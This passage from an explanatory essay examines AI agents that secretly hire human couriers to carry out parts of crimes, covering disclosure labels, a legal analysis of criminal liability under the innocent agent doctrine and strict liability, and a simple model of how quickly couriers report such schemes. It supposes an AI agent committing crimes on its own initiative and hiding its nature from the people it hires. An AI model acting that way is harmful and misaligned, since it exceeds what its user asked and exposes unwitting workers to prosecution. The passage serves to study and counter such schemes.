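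Disclosure might do little to increase h, since RentAHuman's applicants and Luna's staff were willing to work for an AI openly. A courier who learned from a disclosure that her messages came from an AI agent might keep making deliveries.

Labels could help indirectly if most honest businesses used them. A client that claimed to be human but turned out to be a program would then look suspicious, which it hardly does today. Labels would help more if they also named the person or company responsible for the agent, because an AI principal would have to give a false or borrowed name, which the courier or the marketplace could check.

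### Who is guilty when the principal is an AI

Before telling anyone, a courier who discovers the truth may want to know whether she has committed a crime. Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, examined this question mainly under English law in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). He considered AI agents that hire people through online marketplaces to carry out parts of a crime.

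The law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an innocent agent. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Because she did not know about the poison, the court convicted Saunders of murder and not her. The person who knowingly planned the crime is generally the one responsible.

When the planner is an AI, criminal liability may pass to nobody. An AI has no legal identity and cannot have a guilty mind in the law's sense. If a user asked it for something lawful and it committed a crime on its own initiative, the user did not intend the crime, and the developer may not have foreseen it. Krook worked through five scenarios, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker, for a total of 20 possible defendants. He found only one who was clearly liable, a user who deliberately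 told the AI to commit a crime. Ten might be liable, depending on factors such as what they knew, and nine would not be.

In all five scenarios, the hired worker's guilt depended on what she knew. Krook added that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives them a strong reason to find her responsible. She would be in the same position if the principal were an AI with no user behind it.

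To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability, which lets a court convict people without proving that they intended the harm or were careless. Users and hired workers would be liable for commonly known risks, and developers for risks to society. He also expects courts to develop a duty for workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. His example is someone who accepts a huge transfer of money without asking about it. He rejects punishing the AI itself because it could continue as another copy.

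These proposals would weaken the protection the innocent agent principle gives. The courier with the sealed box is innocent today because she knows nothing. Under strict liability, she could be guilty anyway if a court decided that everyone knows the risk of carrying boxes for an unknown client. Her ignorance might count for even less if her client had told her it was an AI.

### Whether fear of prosecution would silence people

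Strict liability might make couriers look more closely at what they carry, which would increase h, but it might also make them afraid to tell anyone what they found, which would reduce r. For a given number of couriers, the wait for the first report depends only on the product of h and r. If the law doubled h and halved r, the wait with 100 couriers would still be ten months. If it doubled h but cut r to a fifth, the law would protect the network by lengthening the wait to 25 months.

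Krook does not discuss this effect. Ukraine offers some evidence against it. The chatbot's launch notice warned that sabotage can lead to ten years in prison for anyone aged 14 or over, yet thousands of people used the chatbot. But somebody who has only received an offer has committed no crime and has nothing to fear from reporting the offer. The service asks people to come forward before they commit a crime and promises to keep their information confidential.

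A courier who has already carried 20 boxes may have evidence against herself on her phone, and she cannot be sure that the police will believe she did not know. Luke Thompson came forward about Libya, but he could say that army intelligence had cleared the job. A courier who had checked with nobody might reasonably decide to block her client's number and say nothing. The AI would then lose her, but the police would learn nothing about the other couriers.

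Existing law gives her some reason to speak early. The innocent agent principle protects her only while she does not know, so each box she carries after finding out worsens her legal position. But this helps only if she knows the law, and even then it may give her a reason to stop but not to report.

The objection is therefore stronger for people who have already done the work than for people who have only received an offer. Lawmakers could meet it by protecting people who report soon after they realise what they are doing, even if they have already done several tasks. If this protection raised r from 0.1 to 0.5, the average wait with 100 couriers would fall from ten months to two. Making developers liable would not frighten couriers in the same way, and would give companies a reason to watch for AI systems that hire people without permission.
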